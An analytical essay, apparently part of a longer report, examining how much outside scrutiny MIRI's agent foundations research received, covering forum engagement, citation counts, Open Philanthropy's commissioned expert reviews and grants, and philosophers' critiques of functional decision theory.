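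MIRI had an interested audience, but much of it was close to MIRI. Only 50 to 100 members could post directly on the Alignment Forum, both at its launch and three years later. To become a member, a researcher usually had to impress several existing members, and working professionally on alignment was not enough. Other people could comment on LessWrong or submit posts for approval. Members of such a forum can give knowledgeable feedback, but the forum is not a good source of outside scrutiny because insiders decide who takes part.

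A forum also attracts people who like commenting on the internet, and they aren't necessarily the people with the most to say about agent foundations. In a discussion of how to review the alignment research of 2018, a CHAI researcher estimated that only a few people at the main organisations really took part in the Alignment Forum: two at CHAI, one from an OpenAI safety team of more than ten, and one at DeepMind. The others' silence is therefore very weak evidence of what they would have thought of MIRI's papers.

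In *Functional Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post, ESRogs (2017) linked to MIRI's new paper on FDT. The only comment came from ESRogs, who added a link to MIRI's blog post. This was little response given that LessWrong users had written about decision theory for years, although they may have discussed the paper elsewhere.

MIRI's annual reports from this period give a more positive picture of openness. *2015 in review* (2016) reports that in the year after MIRI published its agenda, it doubled its core research team and strengthened its connections with academics and industry. MIRI also had its most successful fundraiser so far, which could explain much of the growth. But a count of comments would miss these benefits, and MIRI later expected secrecy to harm recruitment, among other things.

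The reports also show that MIRI assessed its own progress even though it published its work. For each research area, it predicted how much progress it would make and later graded the result. In *2016 in review* (2017), MIRI candidly rated its progress on value specification, the problem of giving an AI system the right goals, as "weak-to-modest" after predicting "modest".

### What citations can and cannot measure

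Citations measure at best how much a paper is discussed, which is a poor guide to its importance, according to Riedel and Deibel, who released a database of research on the safety of transformative AI in December 2020. The database covered about 360 formal publications from 2016 to 2020 by organisations that worked at least partly on safety. They found that papers close to more immediate concerns, such as self-driving cars, had wider audiences and could dominate the counts.

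Citation averages for the whole of AI safety are a poor measure of the response to agent foundations work. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a US organisation, with an average of 48.1 citations each. That average shows that AI safety had plenty of readers, but not how many of them could follow a theorem about idealised agents or would have had any use for it.

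Timing also complicates the counts. Apart from blog posts, all the MIRI work dated 2020 in Riedel and Deibel's database had come out as preprints several years earlier. One example is *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a decision theory paper by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares that was available by 2017 but did not appear in a journal until 2020. Counts from after 2018 therefore mostly reflect interest in old work by a group that had largely stopped publishing.

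*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used co-authorship to study links between research communities, partly because citations are a noisy sign of how people receive an idea. Someone can cite a paper after reading only its abstract, but co-authors have to engage with each other's work. On this measure, logical induction drew little outside involvement, since all five authors wrote for MIRI. *Cheating Death in Damascus* had more, because its co-author Levinstein was an academic philosopher. But co-authorship doesn't measure scrutiny very well either, since someone who finds a serious flaw in a paper rarely becomes one of its authors.

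### Why so few outsiders responded

Published work can get little attention from researchers in neighbouring fields. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics. They had a language model score each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and combined the concerns of both, and they classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Many of those papers may have had no reason to discuss the other field.

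Published work also often goes unchecked in much busier parts of AI safety. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) includes a pilot study that looked for independent verification in ten papers on subjects such as red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) and interpretability, and found none. One researcher did all the coding, and with only ten papers, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of verification extends to about 28%. If the pattern holds, MIRI was right that publishing a paper doesn't guarantee useful scrutiny, and a weak response is little evidence about MIRI's readers in particular, because papers on more popular subjects often go unchecked too.

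At least four explanations could account for the weak response to MIRI, and different evidence would support each of them.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Outsiders had nothing to add | Capable outsiders get the time and money to study the work closely, and still contribute nothing useful |
| The writing was poor | The same readers respond more when someone explains the same result better |
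| The venue was wrong | The same text gets more response when it reaches different readers |
| The topic looked unimportant | Readers can describe the purpose of the work correctly, but still prefer other problems |

Christiano's contributions suggest that outsiders had something to add. A shortage of volunteers would be weak evidence against this, because reading the work takes a lot of time. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research so difficult to evaluate that it organised its own review of five papers and results. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* was written by a philosopher only after Carl Shulman suggested a way to approach the disagreement that wouldn't take much time. In both cases, outsiders examined the work because somebody asked them to, which suggests that a lack of time or invitation was part of the problem.

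Soares provides better evidence that the writing was poor. In MIRI's 2018 update, he apologised that every paper he had written for academic publication did "a pretty bad job" of saying what he had been confused about and how the result made him less confused. He also reported that people who read some of MIRI's papers and tried to infer its motivations often got them badly wrong. He concluded that these readers weren't getting much out of his work anyway. But if the papers didn't explain their motivation, readers could hardly be expected to work it out, and their misunderstandings were a reason to write better papers.

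*Embedded Agents* offers some support for this. Garrabrant and Demski wrote it for a general alignment audience, with illustrations, and it became one of the Alignment Forum's most popular posts. But one newcomer, who started with the series in late 2021 because it came first on the forum's reading list, found it a confusing introduction to alignment and only later came to appreciate it. The comparison with MIRI's formal papers is also imperfect, since the series differed in subject and venue as well as style.

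Soares partly blamed the venues. He knew of nowhere in AI where a researcher could say "we used to be confused about X, and now we can say Y". Y usually sounds obvious once someone states it clearly, so it is hard to present as an impressive result. AI safety as a whole also lacked a venue. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to it, so they had to collect safety papers from other places. The lack of a suitable venue also helps explain the poor writing, because Soares was fitting his results into a format meant for a different kind of work.

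A better venue might not have been enough, because many people thought the topic unimportant. Soares wrote that most people in AI safety looked at MIRI's staff "kind of funny" when they got excited about logical induction. The CHAI researcher who counted the forum's participants thought that neither MIRI's side of the field nor everyone else understood well why the other's work was useful. That researcher expected most of the missing researchers to decline an invitation to help review alignment work on the forum, saying it wasn't worth their time.

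If those researchers understood MIRI's work and still thought it unimportant, MIRI needed to take their indifference seriously as a judgement of the work, especially since proofs can't settle relevance. Their indifference is much weaker evidence that the work was unimportant if they had misunderstood it. Soares's reports of deep misunderstandings suggest that this was common, but he didn't say how many readers he had spoken to. MIRI could have found out with little effort by asking twenty readers to describe a paper's purpose before asking what they thought of it.

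A paper can interest outsiders in a neglected problem by showing them how to make progress on it. In a comment on Riedel and Deibel's database, a researcher who had worked on neural network verification (proving that a network will behave as required over a whole range of inputs) described this happening in that field. Two early papers, by Wong and Kolter and by Raghunathan and colleagues, showed promising approaches, which many other people then tried to extend. MIRI's agenda contained plenty of open problems but few methods that machine-learning researchers could try out and improve.

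Poor explanation and the lack of a suitable venue probably account for much of the weak response. The idea that outsiders had nothing to add has the least support. MIRI could reasonably conclude that its existing papers drew little useful criticism, but it had much less reason to assume that better papers, or direct requests to suitable readers, would also draw little.

### Writing for people outside the community

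David Manheim, who also commented on MIRI's announcement, has argued that alignment researchers should write more often for peer-reviewed journals and conferences. He writes for both forums and journals, and finds that journals require him to think more clearly. He warned that forum writers can easily believe they are making real progress when reviewers would quickly reject their work as incomplete or as repeating research they had never heard of. He also worried that many alignment researchers had never written a peer-reviewed paper and so could not judge the trade-off properly.

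A researcher who disagreed with him thought that getting results into machine-learning conferences took too much time away from research. For some projects, it could halve the amount of research done, or worse if it influenced which problems people chose. Blog posts take far less time, and one written without the community's jargon might reach as many machine-learning researchers as a conference paper that few people read. The researcher thought that alignment researchers, like climate modellers, should spend most of their time working with others in their field, in their own technical language.

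This is a good objection to conference papers as a way to reach a large audience, but Manheim also cared about feedback. A blog post may get no careful readers. If a journal sends a paper out for review, at least a few people have to read it and explain what is wrong with it. The referees may not know much about alignment, but they can find gaps in an argument and point to earlier work.

Manheim also suggested that researchers could get some of this benefit with less effort by posting a preprint, submitting the same paper to a journal, and deciding whether to finish the publication process after reading the reviews. This would not have helped with results that MIRI considered dangerous, but MIRI could have done it for anything it was already willing to release.

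## What did outside experts find when they were asked to review the work?

Two years before MIRI stopped publishing most of its research, Open Philanthropy commissioned expert reviews of several MIRI results before deciding how much money to give the institute. The reviews of three papers are public in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), as are MIRI's replies. These reviews show in detail how experts responded to agent foundations research when asked to read it.

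### How the review worked

MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy:

- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, on how a system of formal logic can reason about its own proofs;
- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy;
- *Inductive Coherence*, on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements in a way that respects the logical relations between them;
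- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, on learning to predict computations whose results take longer and longer to arrive;
- the result on logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

Eight outside academics (seven computer science professors and a graduate student) judged whether the work was sound, new and difficult. Four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) also considered whether it would help reduce risks from advanced AI. Two advisers read each of the first four papers. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and talked with its staff many times. The advisers then met for a day with Dewey, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation.

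Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, so the five results were not simply MIRI's best work. It wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid asking its advisers to judge work that Christiano had helped produce.

Reviewers who could judge both the mathematics and its purpose were hard to find. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* got only one external reviewer, who estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The two advisers who reviewed the paper understood why MIRI cared about the problem, but both said they were not well qualified to assess the technical work.

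No outside academic reviewed logical induction, which MIRI regarded as its most impressive work, because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep the result confidential and there was no paper to send out. The result did get some private scrutiny from Dewey and Christiano, who wrote reviews after hearing a presentation.

### What the reviewers concluded

Both groups found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive overall. *Optimal Predictors* got very mixed reviews, and *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* was the one clear success.

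That paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, is about a program that installs a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system capable of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the program can't simply prove the safety of a successor that uses exactly the same logic. Fallenstein and Kumar gave each version slightly stronger assumptions than the next. A program that has to go through *n* rounds of updates starts by assuming that *n* extremely large sets exist, and each new version assumes one fewer. They also wrote software that automatically proved the theorems this required. The external reviewer knew of no earlier system that could support any chosen number of levels of such reasoning in a general-purpose logic.

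Open Philanthropy compared the total output it reviewed to what one might expect an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" to produce in one to three years. Its advisers thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive. This comparison partly supports the case for outside scrutiny, because a supervisor who knows the field regularly criticizes the student's work.

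Most of the advisers did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing AI risk, though some thought it could help. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, AI is developing much as it would in that scenario. Open Philanthropy called its low opinion of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative", but was more confident that progress so far had been limited.

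Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let the group hire four to six more researchers. It instead gave $500,000 for one year, and the research was only part of the reason. It also wanted to support a variety of approaches, valued MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the alignment problem, and thought MIRI deserved something for the time its staff had spent on the review.

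Open Philanthropy also doubted its own verdict. Christiano had thought about these subjects for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work, possibly because he understood it better. But people also tend to spend longer on subjects they find promising, so his optimism could have been the reason he spent more time on them.

### The objections and MIRI's replies

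In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) answered 24 passages from the reviews. How much he conceded depended largely on the kind of objection.

The most serious technical criticism concerned *Asymptotic Convergence*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor. The paper describes an algorithm that consults many forecasters and eventually predicts as well as the best possible one, if that forecaster is among them. Part of the proof works like a series of fair bets, in which the expected gain is zero given what the bettor knows at the time. An external reviewer noticed that the proof defined this knowledge using a sequence length that also depended on later observations. A bettor who knew the length might therefore learn something about the future, and the bets might no longer be fair.

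The same reviewer found a step that applied an inequality for fixed numbers to a random number, which can give a wrong result. For example, a die has a one in six chance of showing at least 6, but it is certain to show at least whatever number it shows. The reviewer concluded that the validity of the results "cannot be established", but suspected that considerable effort could repair the proof.

Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", but his reply did not mention the inequality. Jessica Taylor wrote clarifications confirming that the quantities depended only on earlier observations, and MIRI added them to the paper. Outside scrutiny helped here, because the three authors had released the paper without noticing that the argument was incomplete.

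Reviewers could also be wrong. The same reviewer asked why the authors had not used a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares replied that the paper contained an example designed to show how such methods fail. In the example, one fair coin toss determines a long run of observations. By the end of a run of heads, the standard method predicts with near certainty that the next observation will be heads, even though a new fair toss will determine it. A short exchange could have settled this, but the review process had little room for one.

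Another external reviewer wanted *Inductive Coherence* to include natural examples in which its algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not. Soares agreed that their absence was a weakness and supplied an example. The standard formal version of arithmetic has infinitely many axioms. If a method treats them as independent and gives each a probability of 90%, the probability that the first 100 are all true is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. The probability that all the axioms are true is zero, so the method can't reason from the assumption that arithmetic is correct. Soares explained that two earlier methods failed in this way.

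His example would have helped the paper's other readers too. The authors evidently knew why their result was an improvement but had not explained it to readers who didn't. The external reviewer of *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* similarly complained that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program. Soares agreed and reported that Kumar was leading a follow-on project, which had been slow because the underlying software needed work.

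Soares conceded much less on relevance. One adviser objected that *Inductive Coherence* described what a reasoner would eventually do given unlimited time, whereas safety depends on what it does in a limited time. A system could satisfy the paper's definition and still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as more computation would eventually correct it. A system that never detected certain patterns could also be safe if its confidence was suitably low. The adviser preferred work like double Q-learning, which corrected a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how good its situation was.

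Soares agreed that such work was valuable, but expected machine-learning researchers to do it without MIRI. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and whether basic research could change the kind of AI that people built first. Another adviser had argued that real systems would use rules of thumb rather than prove theorems. Soares answered that if the rules approximate something that doesn't work, they probably won't work well either.

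An external reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* thought it was odd to study the shortage of computing power with a method that assumed unlimited computing power. MIRI considered this a normal first step, because existing theories of ideal reasoning could not be implemented on any computer at all. That is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't show that MIRI had found the right thing to approximate. Both sides understood the mathematics well enough to discuss it, but they still disagreed about whether the first step led anywhere useful.

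Soares also conceded that the main result of *Asymptotic Convergence* was easy to obtain. One reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive it in a day or two, and Soares agreed with "pretty much all" of that review. He thought the interesting discovery was that the simplest ways to achieve the aims of this paper and of *Inductive Coherence* were incompatible. One method respected logical relations and the other learned from statistical patterns, and trying to combine them led MIRI to logical induction. Reviewers who assessed each paper separately had little chance of seeing the conflict between the methods.

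### Could a predicted result be evidence?

MIRI had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, even if MIRI had made substantial progress. At Beckstead's request, Soares also estimated how the external reviewers would respond to each of the four papers.

| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | Actual response |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
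| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither external reviewer was impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Both external reviewers were critical |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed, including the advisers' reviews |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | The only external reviewer was very favourable |

A result expected under both hypotheses can still be evidence if it is more likely under one of them. Suppose reviewers would be unimpressed by 95% of groups that had made no progress and 80% of groups that had made a lot. A reader who starts out thinking the two are equally likely should lower the probability of a lot of progress from 50% to only about 46% after an unfavourable review, because 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95) is about 0.46. A favourable review would raise it to 80%. On these assumed figures, the review Open Philanthropy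 commissioned could raise the probability that MIRI had made a lot of progress much more than it could lower it.

The details of the reviews are more informative than the overall verdict, because MIRI did not predict all of them. Soares had written that he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws. He was also too pessimistic about one paper, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, which he had thought unlikely to succeed. The reviewers were evidently not equally indifferent to everything MIRI sent.

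Eliezer Yudkowsky had another reason not to judge the work by how impressive it looked. In comments that MIRI shared with Open Philanthropy before the review, he predicted that techniques useful for a safe AI would probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He took a difficult-looking MIRI solution as a sign that its researchers were still confused. By that standard, the reviewers' favourite paper could be one of the less promising ones.

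Some important ideas look obvious afterwards, but so do many unimportant ones. If a group can succeed while experts are indifferent to its work, it needs another way to find out that it is failing. Soares hoped that MIRI's mathematical intuitions would become easier to judge as it built up a record of solving problems or failing to. An outsider can check such a record only if the group says in advance which problems it means to solve and then shows its solutions.

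Dewey's 100 hours are harder to dismiss, because he had the long discussion that MIRI said the other reviewers lacked. Soares later took much of the blame for how those hours went. Dewey had asked which specific failures would occur if AI developers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer directly, when he should have explained that MIRI did not choose its problems that way. Midway through, Dewey wrote down what he had understood, and Soares found many misunderstandings. If Soares had asked him earlier to explain MIRI's views back, they would both have saved a lot of time.

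### Arguments about fairness

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who had talked with MIRI's staff over about three years, called the student comparison "bemusingly unfair". *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* (Cotton-Barratt, 2016) argues that stating a vague problem precisely can be an important achievement even if the solution is then easy. He thought the output might match that of some of the most talented mathematics doctoral students at Oxford, and felt that Open Philanthropy's wording suggested a much lower standard. He also thought quick progress was much easier when filling in the details of an established field than when laying the foundations of a new one, though he agreed that supervision might have made MIRI's writing clearer.

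Steinhardt, one of the four advisers, replied that the reviewers had definitely not measured progress by counting papers, and that he and at least some of the others cared a lot about whether MIRI was building a useful theory. He cited an external reviewer who had asked why the properties in *Inductive Coherence* were the right ones to study and found no good answer. Steinhardt argued that a definition can't be judged separately from what people can prove with it. Cotton-Barratt accepted that he had underestimated how much the review dealt with theory-building, though he remained more willing to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt.

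His reason was that MIRI's researchers had repeatedly failed to explain to him why decision theory mattered for AI safety, then succeeded more than a year later, so a failed explanation did not always mean there was nothing to explain. But he also thought that good explanations are usually easier to find for correct ideas, and he lowered his confidence somewhat when MIRI couldn't give one. Another participant in the discussion had attended a MIRI workshop and promised to write up one of its ideas. He could describe it fairly easily at a party but got lost when he tried to write it down. He thought much of what MIRI knew was folklore of this kind, which reviewers who read only the papers would have missed.

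Gregory Lewis, who had criticised MIRI's lack of tangible achievements more than four years earlier, thought the review was bad news. He could accept that MIRI's approach might not work, since the problem was obscure enough to justify trying several. He was more worried that experts found the research itself unimpressive. He thought the student comparison was a little harsh, given how the papers had been selected. But he could hardly imagine a fairer hearing, because Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, and Open Philanthropy had paid for experts and spent a great deal of time. Lewis wrote that MIRI seemed "more like a mystical tradition than a research group" if it still blamed a lack of understanding.

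Lewis also asked why MIRI had submitted papers that it did not expect to impress anyone. Soares called this an honest miscommunication. MIRI had offered a more polished paper on the "grain of truth" problem of how agents can learn to predict one another when each is as complex as the others. Soares had given that paper at least a 40% chance of a good external review, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other selection criteria. When he warned that the remaining papers would probably do badly, he meant that they were a poor guide to the quality of MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy thought he meant only that the external reviewers would not understand them, and continued to rely on its advisers' reviews of the same papers.

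Soares's explanation weakens the student comparison, which covered a small and partly unsuitable sample. It doesn't answer Lewis's broader objection, because a group that experts can evaluate only after years of conversation can't easily get independent evaluations. By the time readers know enough to judge the work, they may have absorbed the group's assumptions. Lewis bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of MIRI's research would not be more favourable.

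### Why the funder changed its mind

In 2017 Dewey published a longer assessment of the core of the 2014 agenda, the attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories were unsatisfactory and that some mistakes in designing an advanced AI could be catastrophic. But he thought this research had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI, even if it matured and there was little other alignment research. He lowered that estimate to about 10% once he allowed for other approaches, such as training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

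Dewey knew of no one who had used a complete description of ideal reasoning to find or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI, a well-known theory of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, seemed to him a close precedent, and no one had used it this way. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for.

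Dewey also took the lack of enthusiastic AI researchers as evidence against the agenda. He did not think poor communication explained it, because the reviewers had mostly described the papers and their purpose accurately, and had praised some of the work. Reviewers who were dismissing MIRI for social reasons would probably have misunderstood its aims more often. As a counterexample, Dewey cited MIRI's decision theory, which he believed was a significant advance in philosophy even though few professional philosophers had taken it up.

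Despite his doubts, Dewey wanted some of this research to continue, because few others would fund it and it might turn out to be important. He thought MIRI was about the right size for that purpose and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy nevertheless recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years. The yearly amount, $1.25 million, was two and a half times the 2016 grant and not far below the amount Open Philanthropy had decided against. It now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. Lewis lost his bet with Shulman, who chose MIRI to receive the $1,000.

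An outside review of MIRI's work on logical induction played a large part in Open Philanthropy's decision to give it a larger grant. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017), the very positive review came from a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was so excited about MIRI's technical research. It also had a less scientific reason for the larger grant: it had funded several other AI safety projects since 2016, so it worried less that a big grant would look like a special endorsement of MIRI. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) presented the decision as a favourable change in the funder's view of its technical output.

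The advisers had not changed their minds, however. Open Philanthropy wrote that it was still sceptical of the value of MIRI's research, based on the balance of their opinions and arguments. The new review mainly made it more confident that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Such a chance is enough to justify a grant even if the work will probably fail.

If enthusiastic expert reviews are rare for unsuccessful research, a single one can be strong evidence of progress. It is weaker evidence if the funder has already consulted many people. Under the same assumed figures as before, any one expert has a 5% chance of being enthusiastic about a group with no progress and a 20% chance for a group with substantial progress. If the funder consults ten experts, the chance that at least one is enthusiastic rises to about 40% for the first group and 89% for the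 second. At least one enthusiastic review out of ten therefore favours progress by only about two to one, compared with four to one when a single expert is consulted alone. If the other nine were known to be unimpressed, the evidence would slightly favour no progress.

Outsiders could not check how good the expert's reasoning was. In February 2018 a critic of the grant, writing in the discussion below Cotton-Barratt's essay, reported asking Open Philanthropy for its criteria and being told that it had relied largely on the expert's reasoning but did not have permission to share that reasoning or the expert's name. The critic argued that a grant of this size needed a panel of experts, and noted that *Logical Induction* had still not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Open Philanthropy had published critical reviews in 2016 that anyone could examine and MIRI could answer, but the favourable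 review that helped bring in far more money stayed private.

Still, the episode is some evidence against the view that outsiders had little to offer MIRI. In 2016, outside academics could not review the result that later won over this expert, because it was confidential and not yet written up. MIRI then circulated a paper, a qualified stranger read it closely, and within about a year MIRI's largest institutional supporter was giving it much more money. A private group could have shown the same paper to the same person in confidence, but only if the group or its funder had known whom to ask.

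MIRI had expected its nondisclosure policy to make its work harder for donors to judge, but Open Philanthropy continued to fund it. In February 2019, three months after MIRI announced the policy, Open Philanthropy (2019) recommended a further $2,652,500 over two years, this time on the recommendation of a committee that advised on effective altruism grants. A grant of $7,703,750 followed in 2020.

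## Has criticism from academic philosophers corrected the theory?

Few outsiders worked on the same problems as MIRI, except in decision theory. Philosophers had been arguing about decision theory for decades before MIRI proposed FDT, so there were already people qualified to criticise it. If criticism from a neighbouring field can correct this kind of research, it should have done so here.

### One box or two

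The rival theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. An agent finds a transparent box A containing $1,000 and an opaque box B containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice. She put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only box B, and otherwise left it empty.

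Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent picks the action that would be the best news. Taking only box B is good news, because it means the box is 99% likely to be full:

- Box B only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) considers only what its action causes. The million is already either in box B or not, and the agent can't change that. If *p* is the probability that box B is full, box B alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and both boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. A CDT agent therefore takes both. The predictor expects this, so the agent usually leaves with only $1,000.

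EDT agents do worse in a different case, where smoking is harmless but a hidden lesion causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking. An EDT agent who would enjoy smoking refrains, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. A CDT agent smokes, since refraining can't remove the lesion.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a single rule that leads an agent to take one box and to smoke. They compared the predictor and the agent to two calculators that both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, although neither causes the other's answer. An accurate predictor has a model of the agent's decision procedure, so her prediction matches the agent's choice in much the same way. An FDT agent chooses the output of its procedure that would have the best results, counting everything that depends on that output. If the output is "one box", the predictor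 has probably filled box B. The lesion doesn't model anyone's decisions, so the agent can ignore it and smoke.

FDT differs from the older theories, CDT and EDT, when the agent can see what the predictor did. Suppose both boxes are transparent and full. CDT and EDT agents take both boxes. An FDT agent takes only box B and leaves the $1,000, because agents who would take both almost always find box B empty.

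Yudkowsky and Soares admitted that they had no satisfactory account of what would happen if a procedure gave a different output for the same input, and called this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. If a procedure outputs "one box" for a given input, it does so by mathematical necessity, so asking what would happen if it had output "two boxes" is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336.

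### A referee's report

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed the paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended accepting a resubmission with major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been revised once and still had serious problems. Schwarz does not usually publish his referee reports, but he published much of this one in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018).

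Schwarz thought that functional decision theory (FDT) led to "insane recommendations", but he didn't count this against the paper, because journal papers rarely convinced him either. His main example was a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting people and asks for a single $1 payment to keep a ruinous secret. Schwarz thought the victim should obviously pay. An FDT agent may refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave agents alone if they would refuse.

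Whether an FDT agent refuses to pay depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares had discussed a similar case in which exposure costs $1,000,000 and an agent who would pay always gets blackmailed. If the blackmailer wrongly targets a fraction *e* of those who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs *e* × $1,000,000 on average. An FDT agent therefore refuses a demand for $1,000 if *e* is below 0.1%, but refuses a demand for $1 only if *e* is below one in a million. When a commenter accused Schwarz of overlooking this, Schwarz replied that the blackmailer could still be reliable enough for an FDT agent to accept ruin rather than pay $1. He also acknowledged that neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises.

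Schwarz's objections to the paper itself were easier to settle. He thought it confused what would happen if an agent took one box with what would happen if "one box" were the output of FDT. If box B is transparent and empty, then in ordinary English someone who took only that box would get nothing, but much of the paper implied that this person would get a million. Schwarz advised the authors to drop these claims and define FDT entirely in terms of its supposed output, which would have made the theory clearer without changing it.

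Another objection concerned a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from basic requirements on preferences and beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares believed that it applied to FDT. Schwarz pointed out that the theorem requires an agent who supposes an action to imagine performing it. But an FDT agent considering whether to refuse blackmail imagines a world in which the blackmailer probably never wrote, so there is nothing to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares mentioned a conversation with Joyce in 2015, but being in touch with the right expert evidently hadn't prevented the problem.

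Schwarz also noted that they had not discussed two similar proposals, Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*. A small group could easily miss this omission, which a specialist could easily spot.

Schwarz showed how much trouble could come from the gap the authors had admitted. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept everything that follows from a false assumption, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT agents reasoned this way, they would conclude that a different output would leave box B full, empty, and containing a round square. He suggested that an agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box here", which is an ordinary claim that could be true or false.

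The gap also makes some disputes impossible to settle. Schwarz imagined a man deciding whether to have a child. The man knows that parenthood would make him miserable, and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "no children", the son would probably not exist. Schwarz concluded that an FDT agent would have the child and be miserable, while a CDT agent would do neither. One defender replied that the case was impossible, because the father's own existence did not depend on his choice in the same way. Schwarz stood by his conclusion but said he would accept correction if someone applied FDT properly. Nobody can do that without first specifying how to reason about the impossible output.

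### The bomb

The philosopher Will MacAskill made the best-known objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). In his example, you must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will burn you to death if you take that box. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She made a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she expected you to take Right. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will predict your behaviour again.

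CDT and EDT agents pay the $100 and live, while an FDT agent takes Left and burns. As a general policy, taking Left costs nothing unless the predictor makes a mistake, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁴. If you value your life at *V* dollars, taking Left costs *V* × 10⁻²⁴ dollars on average, compared with $100 for taking Right. Taking Right is better only if *V* is more than 10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output.

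MacAskill argued that this violates the very basic principle that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one.

Abram Demski of MIRI, who had commented on a draft, published a long reply below the essay. He preferred to discuss updateless decision theory (UDT), a related theory he considered more precise. A UDT agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value according to the probabilities it had before seeing anything, and here that policy is to take Left. Demski compared someone who objects after seeing the bomb to a gambler who complains about losing a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in their favour. He also thought that anyone who describes a decision problem should explain how agents come to face it, since this determines which policy does best.

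The comparison with gambling is imperfect because a gambler who has lost can't get the money back, while the person looking at the bomb can still take Right. Demski showed that FDT's advice follows from a coherent standard, but not that someone in this position should care more about that standard than about staying alive.

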